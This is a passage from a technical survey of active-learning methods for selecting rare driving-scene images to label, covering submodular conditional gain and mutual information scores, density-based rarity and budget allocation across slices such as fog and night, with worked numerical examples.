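For a batch of ten with $m$ = 6.5, $\Delta_1$ = 0.3 and $\Delta_2$ = 0.8, at least (6.5 − 3)/0.5 = 7 of the images are wanted ones. If even one unwanted image in the pool can reach 0.7, $\Delta_1$ rises to 0.7 and the bound falls to −5, which guarantees nothing. Engineers cannot know $\Delta_1$ without labelling the pool, and a large pool of street scenes almost certainly contains some unwanted images that closely resemble known failures.

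### An outside test and newer methods

The experiments in *TALISMAN*, *SIMILAR* and *PRISM* come from overlapping groups of researchers, and no outside group seems to have repeated the BDD100K tests. *GALAXY* (2022), an independent study, compared its own method with eight others, including *SIMILAR* with FLQMI, in eight imbalanced image-classification settings. Its method did better than all eight other methods.

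*GALAXY* sorts the pool by how strongly the classifier favours a given class, then looks for the point where the true labels change. It labels the image halfway between a known member of the class and a known non-member, and keeps halving the interval. In a perfectly sorted pool of 50,000 images, this takes about 16 labels. It then labels images on both sides of that point, which gives a more balanced batch than uncertainty sampling when the classifier's threshold is in the wrong place.

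In the most extreme of these settings, 500 images belonged to the rare class and 49,500 did not. The result weakens the claim that SMI is the best choice for rare classes, but it doesn't settle whether SMI is best for driving. *GALAXY* works with classes, so engineers would need to label "motorcycle at night" as a separate class. Its tests also used images with one label each.

Rare objects can be even scarcer on real roads. In Embacher and colleagues' driving dataset, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,380. The researchers chose five query images per class for size, variety and lack of obstruction, but still judged the search results unsatisfactory. The search would be harder for an engineer whose only examples are dark, distant motorcycles that the detector missed.

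Newer work on SMI has mostly extended the theory. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (2026) introduces scores that consider both the chosen images and those left behind. These scores suit tasks in which both sets should stay representative. A search for a rare slice, such as motorcycles at night, has a different aim, because engineers would usually be happy to select every such image in the pool.

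Driving datasets from 2025 and 2026 increasingly use rules or written descriptions to specify the wanted cases. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) combines rules with vision-language models to sort driving logs into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists and debris such as furniture. The rules rely on automatic labels for objects, their tracks and their predicted movements, so Waymo can search for interactions that a single image cannot show, such as another car cutting in. However, the rules can miss objects that the automatic labels omit.

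*nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to rate pre-filtered driving clips from 1 to 10 for their value as rare cases. A clip scores highly only if something unusual made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. Clips with an unusual but inconsequential object get 3 or 4, and those with an imminent risk of collision can get 9 or 10. The method needs no query images, so it can find kinds of event that engineers had not thought to look for.

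The rating is less suited to finding what a detector tends to miss. If software was driving and failed to detect a motorcycle at night, the car may have passed it without slowing down, and the clip would get a low score unless the two nearly collided. A search based on query images could still select that clip, because the search depends on the motorcycle's appearance, not the car's reaction. Both datasets are also intended for models that plan or reason about driving, so they do not test whether the chosen clips would improve a detector's AP on a rare slice.

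## Choosing images that add to what is already labelled

Engineers need a query set to search with SMI, so they cannot search for a failure they have no example of. The search also does not account for which images are already labelled. For example, the labelled set may have 2,000 motorcycles under street lamps and none on unlit roads. If the query images happen to show street lamps, the search will return more images with street lamps. Submodular conditional gain (SCG) needs no query set and scores a batch by how much it adds to the labelled images.

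### Submodular conditional gain

For a batch $A$ and a conditioning set $P$, which is usually the labelled set, SCG is

$$f(A\mid P)=f(A\cup P)-f(P)$$

Suppose, as before, that $f$ counts distinct conditions, and that the labelled images $P$ show cars, daylight and rain. An image of a car in daylight fog has an SCG of 1, because $f(A\cup P)$ is 4 and $f(P)$ is 3. Adding a second such image, or more images of cars in daylight rain, leaves the SCG at 1. Since $P$ stays fixed while the batch grows, SCG has diminishing returns whenever $f$ does. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee then holds, as long as adding an image never lowers $f$.

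The facility-location version, FLCG, follows in two steps. In facility location, each image $i$ in the unlabelled pool $U$ contributes its similarity to the nearest member of the set. Once the batch joins the labelled images, that nearest member is in either $A$ or $P$, so image $i$ contributes the larger of the two similarities. Subtracting what $P$ contributed alone leaves

$$f(A\mid P)=\sum_{i\in U}\max\Big(\max_{j\in A}S_{ij}-\max_{j\in P}S_{ij},\;0\Big)$$

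A pool image therefore counts only if something in the batch is closer to it than anything labelled is.

There is also a log-determinant version, LogDetCG:

$$f(A\mid P)=\log\det\!\left(S_A-S_{A,P}\,S_P^{-1}\,S_{A,P}^{\top}\right)$$

With one chosen image and one labelled image at similarity $s$, this is $\log(1-s^2)$, which falls steeply as $s$ approaches 1. Unlike FLCG, it does not depend on the rest of the pool.

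### When the most novel image is junk

Suppose a pool contains three images that do not resemble one another: a near-duplicate of a labelled image, a foggy scene, and a frame from a camera with a dirty lens. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its FLCG gain is 1 minus its similarity to the nearest labelled image. Now suppose the pool also contains two more foggy scenes, each 0.8 similar to the first and 0.4 similar to the labelled data.

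| Candidate | Similarity to labelled data | Gain in the pool of three | Gain with two more foggy scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First foggy scene | 0.40 | 0.60 | **1.40** |
| Dirty-lens frame | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.90 |

In the pool of three, FLCG picks the dirty-lens frame, even though a detector may learn nothing from it. In the larger pool, the first foggy scene also represents the other two. Each of those adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which raises the first scene's gain to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4, so FLCG picks that scene instead. LogDetCG would still rank the dirty-lens frame first, no matter how many foggy scenes the pool held.

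This protection is limited. After the first foggy scene enters the batch, the others gain only 0.2 each, so FLCG picks the dirty-lens frame second. Dirt on a lens also usually lasts for more than one frame. If the pool has three such frames, each 0.95 similar to the others, choosing one gains 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.6, well above the gain from a foggy scene. FLCG in effect favours images that are both new and numerous, which is a drawback when the aim is to find rare slices.

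Dividing a large pool makes this worse, but is often necessary because FLCG compares every pair of pool images. Suppose the pool has 100 images of motorcycles at night, with the same similarities as the foggy scenes. In an undivided pool, choosing one would gain 0.6 + 99 × 0.4 = 40.2. If the pool is split into 50 partitions, each has two of these images on average, and the gain falls to 1.0, barely above that of a lone dirty-lens frame. In a partition with only one, the motorcycle image gains 0.6 and ranks below the dirty-lens frame.

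Active learning has failed in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures, because of groups of examples that the models fail to learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a wide range of selection rules on five models and four datasets, and found that they failed to beat random choice. The rules tended to select these groups, called collective outliers, which include questions that require outside knowledge. Active learning was more efficient when the pool contained fewer of them.

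Some dirty-lens frames are worth labelling, though. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), a method for searching driving logs, counts sensor degradation caused by sudden weather changes among the rare events worth finding. A detector that has to work behind a smeared lens needs some smeared frames in its training data. But if the smear hides the whole road, annotators have nothing to draw boxes around.

### Combining novelty with relevance

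When engineers do have a query set $Q$, they can ask for images that resemble it and also differ from $P$. The score for this is submodular conditional mutual information (SCMI):

$$I_f(A;Q\mid P)=f(A\cup P)+f(Q\cup P)-f(A\cup Q\cup P)-f(P)$$

This is SMI with every $f$ replaced by its gain over $P$. Its facility-location form, FLCMI, is

$$I_f(A;Q\mid P)=\sum_{i\in U}\max\Big(\min\big(\max_{j\in A}S_{ij},\,\max_{j\in Q}S_{ij}\big)-\max_{j\in P}S_{ij},\;0\Big)$$

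Suppose the query is a foggy image with a similarity of 0.8 to all three foggy scenes, 0.3 to the near-duplicate and 0.1 to the single dirty-lens frame. Choosing the first foggy scene scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for each of the three foggy scenes, or 1.2 in total. With this query, the dirty-lens frame scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the near-duplicate also scores 0 because it is closer to the labelled data than to the query.

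The example also shows two weaknesses of FLCMI. After the first foggy scene, no other image can raise the score, so the greedy algorithm would fill the rest of the batch arbitrarily. A larger and more varied pool only delays this. FLCMI can also overlook slices whose background is common. A motorcycle at night might have a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.85 to a labelled image of an empty dark street, so it would add nothing to the score even though it is exactly what the engineers want.

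SCMI includes the other scores as special cases. It becomes SMI when the conditioning set is empty, and SCG when the query set is the whole pool. (A table in *SIMILAR* gives an empty query set for SCG, but under the paper's own definition every batch would then score zero.) Like SMI, SCMI is not always submodular, as Kothawade and colleagues note in *PRISM*, but FLCMI is submodular.

Engineers also have to decide what to include in $P$. For a pool with both rare classes and many duplicates, *SIMILAR*, by Kothawade and colleagues, proposes conditioning on the labelled set without its rare examples. If the few labelled images of motorcycles at night stayed in $P$, the score would make similar images less likely to be selected.

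### Tests with duplicates and irrelevant images

*SIMILAR* tests SCG and SCMI separately, always on small images with one label each. For the duplicate test, Kothawade and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and copied 1,000 of them so that each appeared ten times. These repeated photographs made up 10,000 of the 14,000 images in the final pool. The classifier started with 500 labelled images and received 500 more per round. The MNIST version was a tenth of the size.

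FLCG and LogDetCG ended about 3 to 5 points of accuracy ahead of the other methods, including BADGE, and chose more distinct images. The lead appeared in later rounds, as the labelled set grew. This fits the paper's explanation that BADGE selects a varied batch but does not compare it with images from earlier rounds.

LogDetCG did better than FLCG, possibly because copies inflate FLCG's sum. Labelling a photograph with a similarity of 0.4 to the labelled data adds 0.6 to the sum if the photograph appears once and 6 if it appears ten times, so FLCG labels the repeated photographs first. Driving recordings have the same problem because they contain many near-identical frames. They are also harder to handle than exact copies, which have a similarity of 1, because passing traffic or a change of light can lower the measured similarity between two frames of one scene.

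In the test with irrelevant images, only eight of the ten classes counted as relevant. The CIFAR-10 pool had 4,000 relevant images and 10,000 irrelevant ones. The MNIST pool had only 400 relevant images and 10,000 irrelevant ones, so a random batch of 20 would contain fewer than one relevant image on average. After each round, the researchers added the newly labelled relevant images to the query set and the irrelevant ones to the conditioning set. They also trained the classifier on an extra "irrelevant" class, which they ignored when testing it.

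SCMI beat the existing methods by about 5 to 10 points of accuracy on the relevant classes, and its results varied least between runs. Most of this advantage came from the query set. SMI alone did about as well in the early rounds, when people had not yet identified many irrelevant images, and SCMI led it by 2 to 3 points later. A driving team could use the same procedure for dirty-lens frames. People would label a few and mark them as useless, and later rounds would avoid similar frames. The team would still have to label at least one example of each kind of useless frame.

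In a smaller experiment that combined rare classes with a pool repeated five times, both SMI and SCMI beat the other methods. Kothawade and colleagues suggest that SMI alone may be enough in such cases because rare classes are generally not redundant. That is doubtful for video, where a rare motorcycle can appear in dozens of consecutive frames.

### ADD: searching first for anything unfamiliar

ADD, the 2022 method for classes and slices missing from the labelled set, uses SCG and SMI one after the other. Kothawade and colleagues start with the labelled set as $P$, an empty query set, and a list $K$ of the known classes or conditions. Each round then runs as follows:

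1. Train the model on the labelled set and recompute the similarities.
2. While the search for unknowns is on, choose the batch with the highest SCG given $P$. Once it is off, choose the batch with the highest SMI with the query set.
3. Have people label the batch. Add known kinds of image to $P$ and unknown kinds to the query set.
4. If the batch contained no new kinds, turn the search for unknowns off. Otherwise, add the new kinds to $K$.

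The printed algorithm gets the test in the last step wrong. With $A^C$ as the set of classes in the batch, both the text and the pseudocode turn the search off when $A^C\cap K=\emptyset$. This condition means that the batch contains no *known* classes. The text describes the opposite, a batch with "no new concepts", for which the correct test is

$$A^C\setminus K=\emptyset$$

or, in words, every class in the batch is already known. If the known classes are car and bus, the two tests behave like this:

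| Classes in the batch | Printed test | Intended test |
|---|---|---|
| Car and bus | Keep searching | Switch to SMI |
| Car and motorcycle | Keep searching | Keep searching |
| Motorcycle and bicycle | Switch to SMI | Keep searching |

A program that followed the test as printed would hardly ever switch from SCG to SMI, because almost every batch contains something familiar. The results compare SCG followed by SMI with other rules, so the experiments presumably used the intended test.

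Even the intended test can stop too early, because it ends the search permanently after one batch without a discovery, and a batch of 50 can easily miss a slice that makes up 0.1% of the pool. If the first batch finds nothing new, the query set is still empty and SMI has no examples to match. Requiring several unsuccessful batches in a row would be safer. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (2024) describes the difficulty as a trade-off between exploring new classes and learning the existing ones, which is hard to settle when the number of classes is unknown.

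ADD's clearest result is on MNIST. The labelled set had 1,000 images of each of seven digits and none of the other three. The pool had 7,150 images, including 50 of each missing digit. Using SCG and then SMI gave about 5 to 15 points higher accuracy on the missing digits than uncertainty sampling, BADGE or random choice. A variant that switched from SCG to SCMI found all 150 images of the missing digits within five rounds of 50 images, where random choice would have found about five. SMI reached the same accuracy in later rounds with much less computation. Results on CIFAR-10 and on images of colon tissue were similar.

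The evidence on unknown slices comes only from handwritten digits. The classifier had to recognise digits in both English and Kannada, an Indian language. Its labelled set included the English 1, 5 and 6 but not the Kannada ones, so the missing images belonged to known classes in an unknown condition. They made up about 3% of the pool, and the graph-cut version found the most of them. The reported gain in accuracy is about 5 to 7 points in the abstract but 5 to 15 in the results section.

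A Kannada digit has a different shape from the English digit of the same value, so this test is more like finding a new class than telling a motorcycle at night from one by day. The digits also have no roads or buildings around them. A method that passes the test may still miss an unfamiliar condition in a street scene.

Kothawade and colleagues tested ADD for object detection on PASCAL VOC, again with boats and bottles as the target classes. The 1,133 labelled images contained neither, and the pool had at most 150 objects of each. ADD improved average AP on the two classes by about 5 to 7 points over the other rules. The researchers left out SCMI and the log-determinant scores because the number of region proposals made them too computationally demanding, so they did not test the combined score for detection. They also note that the method needs features that separate known from unknown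 examples.

### Rare objects and merely difficult ones

Waymo's 2022 work on rare vehicles measures rarity by density instead of by distance from the labelled set. Besides using disagreement among five detectors, which picks out hard objects as well as rare ones, Jiang and colleagues estimate how often objects like a given one occur. This takes three steps:

1. A lidar detector trained on the labelled recordings runs over these and the unlabelled ones. For each box it detects, the program pools the features from that region and compresses them into a shorter list $x$.
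2. A normalizing flow learns how the features are distributed. This is a network that converts $x$ reversibly into a variable $z$ with a simple bell-shaped distribution.
3. The program scores each object's rareness as $r=-\log p(x)$.

Because the conversion is reversible, the flow gives the probability density exactly:

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The last term measures how much the flow stretches the space around $x$. The flow has to spread the points in a crowded region apart to turn it into a smooth bell curve, so the term is large where examples are common and small where they are scarce.

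This definition of rarity can give different results from SCG. Suppose a fleet expands to a snowy city, and a third of its new recordings show snow while none of the labelled ones do. Snow scenes would have a high SCG but would not be rare by density. FLCG would rank them highly partly because there are so many, whereas a density measure gives high scores to images with few neighbours. A single odd frame scores highly on both measures if nothing else in the pool has a larger gain.

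The rarest labelled objects in the Waymo Open Dataset included oversized trucks, a loading ramp, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and a few boxes that people had drawn wrongly. Because some apparently rare objects are mistakes, a person first checks that each selected object exists. If it does, people label its whole track (every frame in which it appears), and the program removes all other detections of it from the list to avoid using up the budget on repeated frames of one object.

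In the experiments, people had fully labelled 10% of the training recordings, and each rule chose another 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the remainder. The detector supplied labels for everything else. Jiang and colleagues used vehicles longer than seven metres as a stand-in for rare objects.

| Selection rule | Large vehicles among chosen tracks | AP on large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | 35.5% |
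| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% | 35.3% |
| Disagreement, with hard objects removed | 24.6% | 47.8% |
| Density | 30.6% | 48.3% |

Selecting images by disagreement alone yielded five times as many large vehicles as random choice, but AP was no higher, probably because many of the vehicles were too distant or hidden to improve the detector much. Removing the hard objects raised AP by more than 12 points. Using the true labels to find the detector's worst errors gave an AP of 34.1%, even lower than random choice.

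Letting the detector label the rest of the data, with no extra human labels, raised AP on all vehicles from 84.5% to 85.4% but also lowered AP on large vehicles from 37.8% to 35.0%. The overall AP alone would have hidden this loss. A stronger automatic labeller raised AP on large vehicles to 41.9% on its own, and to 57.1% when combined with tracks chosen by density after removing hard objects. Labelling every recording by hand gave 60.2%, while the combined method reached 61.2% when people labelled 6% of the remaining tracks. The 30.97% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and corresponds to about 13.5 points of AP.

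Choosing the tracks with the largest predicted boxes gave better results on large vehicles than choosing by density (49.8% compared with 48.3%), but worse results on vehicles overall. Developers who know which condition is failing may therefore do better to search for it directly, and use density to look for conditions they have not thought of. Large vehicles were fairly common in this test, at nearly 4% of all vehicles. The flow scores only boxes that the detector outputs, so it cannot score objects that the detector misses.

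### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025), the most direct successor to ADD, searches inside images instead of choosing whole ones. It applies SCG to a detector's region proposals to find objects of classes the detector has never learned. The method starts with 500 proposals per image and discards those with less than a 0.2 chance of containing any object. It sets aside the remaining proposals that match known objects, then uses SCG to pick a share of the others that look least like those objects and treats them as background. It then chooses the ten proposals with the highest SCG given both the known objects and this background. The detector trains on these ten as "unknown" objects, without people labelling them first.

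Adding background to the conditioning set addresses the junk problem, because a patch of road or sky no longer counts as novel. On a benchmark built from COCO and PASCAL VOC, the detector's recall on unknown objects rose from 24.6% to 57.9% in the first stage, from 26.3% to 53.6% in the second and from 29.1% to 69.6% in the third. Accuracy on known classes changed little. Nearly all of the rise came from the selection step, since the paper's new training objective alone made almost no difference to recall.

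The method's weak point is how it identifies background. A patch of sky looks unlike any known object, but so might a type of vehicle that the detector has never seen. When Majee and colleagues assigned half of the proposals to the background instead of 30%, recall fell in all three stages. The method still selects some spurious regions. They report no results on driving images, and the method looks for unknown classes, so it may not find a known class in an unfamiliar condition.

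Work on roadside cameras gives stronger evidence that novelty can mislead when used alone. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, select images in three stages. The first keeps images in which the network can estimate distances confidently, the second balances the classes, and the third looks for unusual arrangements of objects. The later stages use conditional gains. For class balance, the underlying function is

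$$\Phi(S)=\sum_c \log\big(\epsilon+N_c(S)\big)$$

where $N_c(S)$ is roughly how much of class $c$ the detector predicts in the set $S$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Raising a class from 1 to 2 adds about 0.69, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds about 0.01, so images with pedestrians and cyclists gain more than another street full of cars. In the third stage, the method discards the most extreme arrangements and prefers moderately unusual ones.

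This order gave an AP of 38.50%, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the hardest test setting. Looking for unusual arrangements first, then confident distances, then class balance gave 28.58%, below the 34.74% from random choice. Core-set selection, which also seeks images far from the labelled ones, did worse than random choice with two of the three detectors tested.

Mao and colleagues also had people sort images by whether the content was clear from a single view. With the same budget and class balance, detectors trained on the ambiguous images did worse on cars and pedestrians than detectors trained on the clear ones. Both groups of detectors used the dataset's original labels, so the difference does not come from annotators guessing at hard images during the experiment.

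The first stage could hurt a search for rare slices, however, because distances are probably harder to estimate in fog and darkness. The three-stage method also did not lead on pedestrians in the same test, scoring 17.67% against 18.07% for a competing rule that combines uncertainty with variety.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures how rare a scene is from its existing text annotations. A language model extracts the elements of each scene, and a program scores each element by its inverse document frequency, which is usually the logarithm of the total number of scenes divided by the number that mention the element. In 100,000 scenes, an element mentioned in half of them would score 0.7, and one mentioned in only ten scenes would score 9.2. The researchers ranked scenes by these scores and checked them by hand before choosing 1,000 for a benchmark. The scores make it easy to see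 why a scene counts as rare, but the method can only count elements that the annotations mention, so an unlabelled pool would first need captions.

Selecting for variety alone may still miss the rarest cases. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) selects individual objects to label for 3D detection from a single camera, using several deliberately different models and general-purpose visual embeddings. On KITTI, a long-established driving dataset, it matched the accuracy of full labelling with 60% of the labels. The paper lists extreme class imbalance as a limitation, because the method may select too few objects from the rarest categories.

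## Dividing the labelling budget among slices

The methods described so far label the same number of images in every round, whatever the latest recordings show. If a fleet meets fog on one day in fifty and its engineers label 250 images every day, only about 2% of the newly labelled images will show fog, however well the engineers choose among the foggy images. Labelling fewer images on clear days would leave more of the budget for foggy days. Engineers then need a rule for setting each slice's share of the budget. That share can depend on how many labelled images the slice already has, how badly the model performs on it, or how much the model would improve with more labels.

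### Saving labels for rare episodes

STREAMLINE, a method published by Beck and colleagues in 2023, divides the labelling budget according to slice size. It is designed for images that arrive in batches, or episodes, each from a single condition. Each episode replaces the unlabelled pool, so engineers have only one chance to label its images. In each round, the method identifies the episode's slice, sets the number of images to label, and selects them.

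To identify the slice, the program computes FLQMI between the episode's images $U$ and the labelled images $P_i$ of each slice. It then picks the slice with the highest value of

$$\frac{I(U;P_i)}{|U|+|P_i|}$$

FLQMI adds up one best-match similarity for every image in the two sets being compared, so large slices get high totals. Dividing the total by the number of images in both sets gives an average. For example, 500 foggy images might have best-match similarities of 0.6 with a clear-weather slice of 1,000 images and 0.8 with a fog slice of 200. The clear-weather slice has the higher total (1,500 × 0.6 = 900, against 700 × 0.8 = 560), but the fog slice, which is the correct match, has the higher average.

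The budget for the round depends on whether engineers have designated the slice as common or rare. With $B$ as the normal budget, $\rho$ as a minimum fraction and $\beta$ as the size of the smallest slice, a common slice $P_t$ gets

$$b=\rho B+(1-\rho)B\,\frac{\beta}{|P_t|}$$

The more a common slice outnumbers the smallest one, the closer its budget falls to the minimum, $\rho B$. The unspent labels, $B-b$, go into savings, $\gamma$. A rare slice gets the full budget plus some or all of the savings:

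$$b=B+\max\big(\min(\gamma,\;d-B),\,0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of images the slice would need to reach the average size of the common slices. The normal budget already supplies $B$ of them, so the savings have to cover only $d-B$. If the rule used $B-d$ instead, it would release no savings whenever $d$ was larger than $B$, which is when the slice needs them most.

The table follows three rounds with $B$ = 250 and $\rho$ = 0.5, starting from 1,000 common images and 200 rare ones.

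| Round | Labels in the round | Savings afterwards | Common images | Rare images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1: common | 150 | 100 | 1,150 | 200 |
| 2: common | 147 | 203 | 1,297 | 200 |
| 3: rare | 453 | 0 | 1,297 | 653 |

Common images now outnumber rare ones by about 2.0 to 1, down from 5 to 1. With a fixed budget of 250 per round, the same 750 labels would have given 1,500 common images and 450 rare ones, or 3.3 to 1.

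The two slices never become equal if this pattern of rounds continues. In the long run, the ratio $r$ of common to rare images has to match the ratio in which each cycle of three rounds adds them:

$$r=\frac{250+250/r}{500-250/r}$$

The solution is about 1.37, compared with 2.0 for fixed budgets. Even with a minimum fraction of zero, the ratio would settle at about 1.2.

The program chooses the images using FLCG, the novelty score, but compares the episode only with labelled images from the same slice. A foggy street can therefore count as new even if the labelled set has many similar streets in clear weather.

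### What the budget rule leaves out

The rule assumes that engineers can move labels freely between rounds. A company with a fixed team of annotators may not be able to carry unused hours from a quiet week into a later round. Saved labels are also useless if the next foggy drive yields only 300 images, or if no fog comes before the project ends. When the rare slice arrives first, no labels have been saved yet, so it gets the normal 250.

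All rare slices share the same savings, so the order in which they arrive also affects how many labels each one gets. Suppose the common slices average 1,000 images, rain has 400, fog has 20, and the savings stand at 300. If rain comes next, it gets the normal budget of 250 plus all the savings and grows to 950 images. Fog then gets only the normal budget and ends at 270, although it was much rarer than rain. Beck and colleagues made only one slice rare in each dataset, so they did not test this case.

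The rule also counts images, not the objects in them. In the earlier example, only 100 of the pool's 30,000 night images showed motorcycles. If engineers chose night images at random, the 203 extra labels in the table would add, on average, fewer than one image of a motorcycle at night. STREAMLINE can therefore balance night against day and still leave the detector with almost no motorcycles to learn from.

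### Tests on driving data

Beck and colleagues tested STREAMLINE on the driving datasets BDD100K, KITTI and Cityscapes (a collection of city street scenes). They started each test with five times as many common images as rare ones, and the rare slice arrived every third round. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector with a normal budget of 250 images, or 200 on Cityscapes, and put two copies of every image in the pool to imitate repetitive video. They also ran image-classification tests on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and on satellite images (PovertyMap).

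| Dataset | Rare slice | STREAMLINE's lead on the rare slice |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Night | About 2 points of mAP |
| KITTI | Computer-generated fog | Nearly 8 points of mAP |
| Cityscapes | Computer-generated rain | None clear by the end |
| iWildCam | One group of camera locations | About 3 points of accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Urban areas | About 5 points of accuracy |

On Cityscapes, STREAMLINE led for part of the experiment, but other methods ended with a similar mAP. Beck and colleagues suggest that its lead grows as conditions obscure objects more, since the rain was light and the fog heavy. That is plausible, but each condition came from a different dataset, and only the night images were real. Generated fog follows a formula, so a detector may learn more about it from a few hundred labelled examples than it would about real fog from the same number.

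On test sets with equal numbers of common and rare images, overall mAP was about the same as with the other methods, except on KITTI, where it was higher. Extra labels for the rare slice therefore did not cause an obvious loss elsewhere. All these scores are averages over object classes, so they do not show how well any one class was detected at night.

The detection tests compared STREAMLINE with random choice, three uncertainty rules and plain facility location, which selects a representative batch. They did not include *TALISMAN*, *SIMILAR* or any other method that searches for a target slice, so they cannot show whether STREAMLINE beats a targeted search.

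The test design also limits what a selection rule can achieve. Every image in a foggy episode is foggy, so even random selection yields 250 labelled foggy images in that round. A method can label more only with a larger budget, and only STREAMLINE's budget could grow.

The classification tests included *SIMILAR*, which selected images by FLQMI. It is good at finding rare images in a mixed pool, but each episode in these tests came from one slice, so this ability was of little use. Selecting the images closest to those already labelled may simply have added repeats.

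### Which part of STREAMLINE matters most

An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, supports the view that the flexible budget accounted for most of the gain. On PovertyMap, replacing the flexible budget with a fixed one reduced rare-slice accuracy more than replacing FLCG with random choice did. Both reduced versions still beat plain facility location. Random choice with a flexible budget may therefore be a strong method that needs very little computation when episodes are easy to tell apart.

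The ablation seems to have used a minimum fraction of 0.5, while the main PovertyMap experiment used 0.825. With a normal budget of 500 and a ratio of 5 to 1, the first common round saves 200 labels at 0.5 but only 70 at 0.825. The lower setting gives the budget rule more influence, so the ablation may overstate the rule's importance in the main experiment. The balance between budget and selection could also differ for street scenes, because each satellite image has one label, while one foggy street image may contain twenty objects and another none.

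### Streams without clear boundaries

Beck and colleagues acknowledge in STREAMLINE's appendix that many streams change gradually. A car may drive from clear air into mist and then fog within ten minutes. If those ten minutes form one episode, the program assigns all of it to a single slice. If that slice is clear weather, the foggy images compete for a reduced budget. Beck and colleagues suggest selecting images more often, so that each episode is shorter and less mixed.

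STREAMLINE also needs a complete list of slices in advance. The appendix proposes starting a new slice whenever an episode falls below a similarity threshold. The researchers did not test this, and the right threshold could be hard to set because an unusual street in clear weather may also look unlike anything labelled. They also warn that the method favours whichever slices people designate as rare, so a poor choice could widen the gaps between slices.

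Other streaming methods do not use slices. Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) introduced VeSSAL in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*. It decides whether to label each image as it arrives, balancing uncertainty against variety to meet a chosen labelling rate. This suits a fixed team of annotators better than saving labels does, but VeSSAL reserves no labels for conditions that have yet to appear. *ADAL-R* adjusts its labelling when it detects drift (a change in the incoming data). A sudden change in weather could trigger extra labelling in a similar way, but the method is for regression (predicting a number) and would need adapting for object detection.

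### A small slice can be easy

Dividing labels by slice size works only if the small slices are the ones where the model does badly. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) give a simple counterexample in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*. They generated two groups of points, each containing two classes, and trained one linear classifier for both groups. The centres of the two classes were 5.7 units apart in the easier group and 2.8 units apart in the harder one.

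Shekhar and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,001 mixtures of the groups. Accuracy on the worse-off group peaked when about 23% of the training points came from the easier group. If the easier group started with 10% of the points, a rule that equalised group sizes would keep adding to it well past the best mixture. When the researchers changed the distances so that the other group was easier, the best mixture shifted the other way.

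A detector may need only a few hundred labelled examples to recognise trucks at dawn reliably, because trucks are large and look much the same at any hour. It may still miss many pedestrians at night after thousands of examples, because they are small, dark and varied. A rule that favours the slice with the fewest labelled examples would send the next labels to the trucks.

### Labelling where the loss is highest

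A rule based on loss directly targets the slice on which the model does worst. With $L_i(\theta)$ as the model's average loss on slice $i$ when its weights are $\theta$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\;L_i(\theta)$$

This is close to improving worst-slice performance, although a detector's training loss and its AP do not always rank slices in the same order.

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple way to pursue this goal. At each step, a program measures the current model's loss on a fixed comparison set for each group, draws a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model slightly to fit it. After many steps, the program returns the average of the models from all the steps.

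For convex losses, whose curve has a single valley, they prove that the worst group's expected loss ends up close to the best achievable value. After $T$ steps, it exceeds that value by at most

$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt T}+2R$$

The constants $W$ and $L$ depend on the range of possible models and the steepness of the loss, and $R$ is the largest error likely to come from the comparison sets. More steps shrink only the first term. The second term depends on the smallest comparison set and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its size, so halving the term takes about four times as many examples of the rarest slice. Those examples also need labels, which a budget covering only training images omits.

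Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover detectors. In tests on tables of personal and community data, the method reduced the worst group's loss, usually while raising the loss of other groups. It also helped the worst-off age group in a test with a small neural network trained on hospital records, but none of the tests used images.

### Allowing for uncertain losses

The measured loss on a rare slice can be far from the true loss. If a detector happens to do well on the ten foggy images in a comparison set, a rule that chooses slices by measured loss may select no foggy images for many rounds. Shekhar and colleagues therefore add a bonus to each group's measured loss, with larger bonuses for groups that have fewer examples. They take the next example from the group with the highest total.

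The method also requires every group to have at least about $t^{\xi}$ training examples by round $t$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\xi$ = 0.5, the minimum is about 100 examples per group by round 10,000. Each draw supplies two labelled examples, one for training and one for measuring the loss, so half the labels never train the model.

Under the assumptions of the method's main theory, the best mixture gives all groups equal loss. One of these assumptions is that the best classifier for one group does worse on every other group. Shekhar and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if one group is much easier than another, and Abernethy and colleagues object that it often fails in practice. For example, a detector trained only on pedestrians at night might do better on pedestrians in daylight.

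Zang, Turkcan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions*, bring this approach to object detection. Their rule chooses which source to label from next, starting with no labels at all. In round $t$, it picks the source $k$ with the highest value of

$$\hat L_k+C\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{2\,n_k}}$$

Here $\hat L_k$ is the measured loss, $n_k$ is the number of labelled images from the source, $C$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is a constant of at least 1/2.

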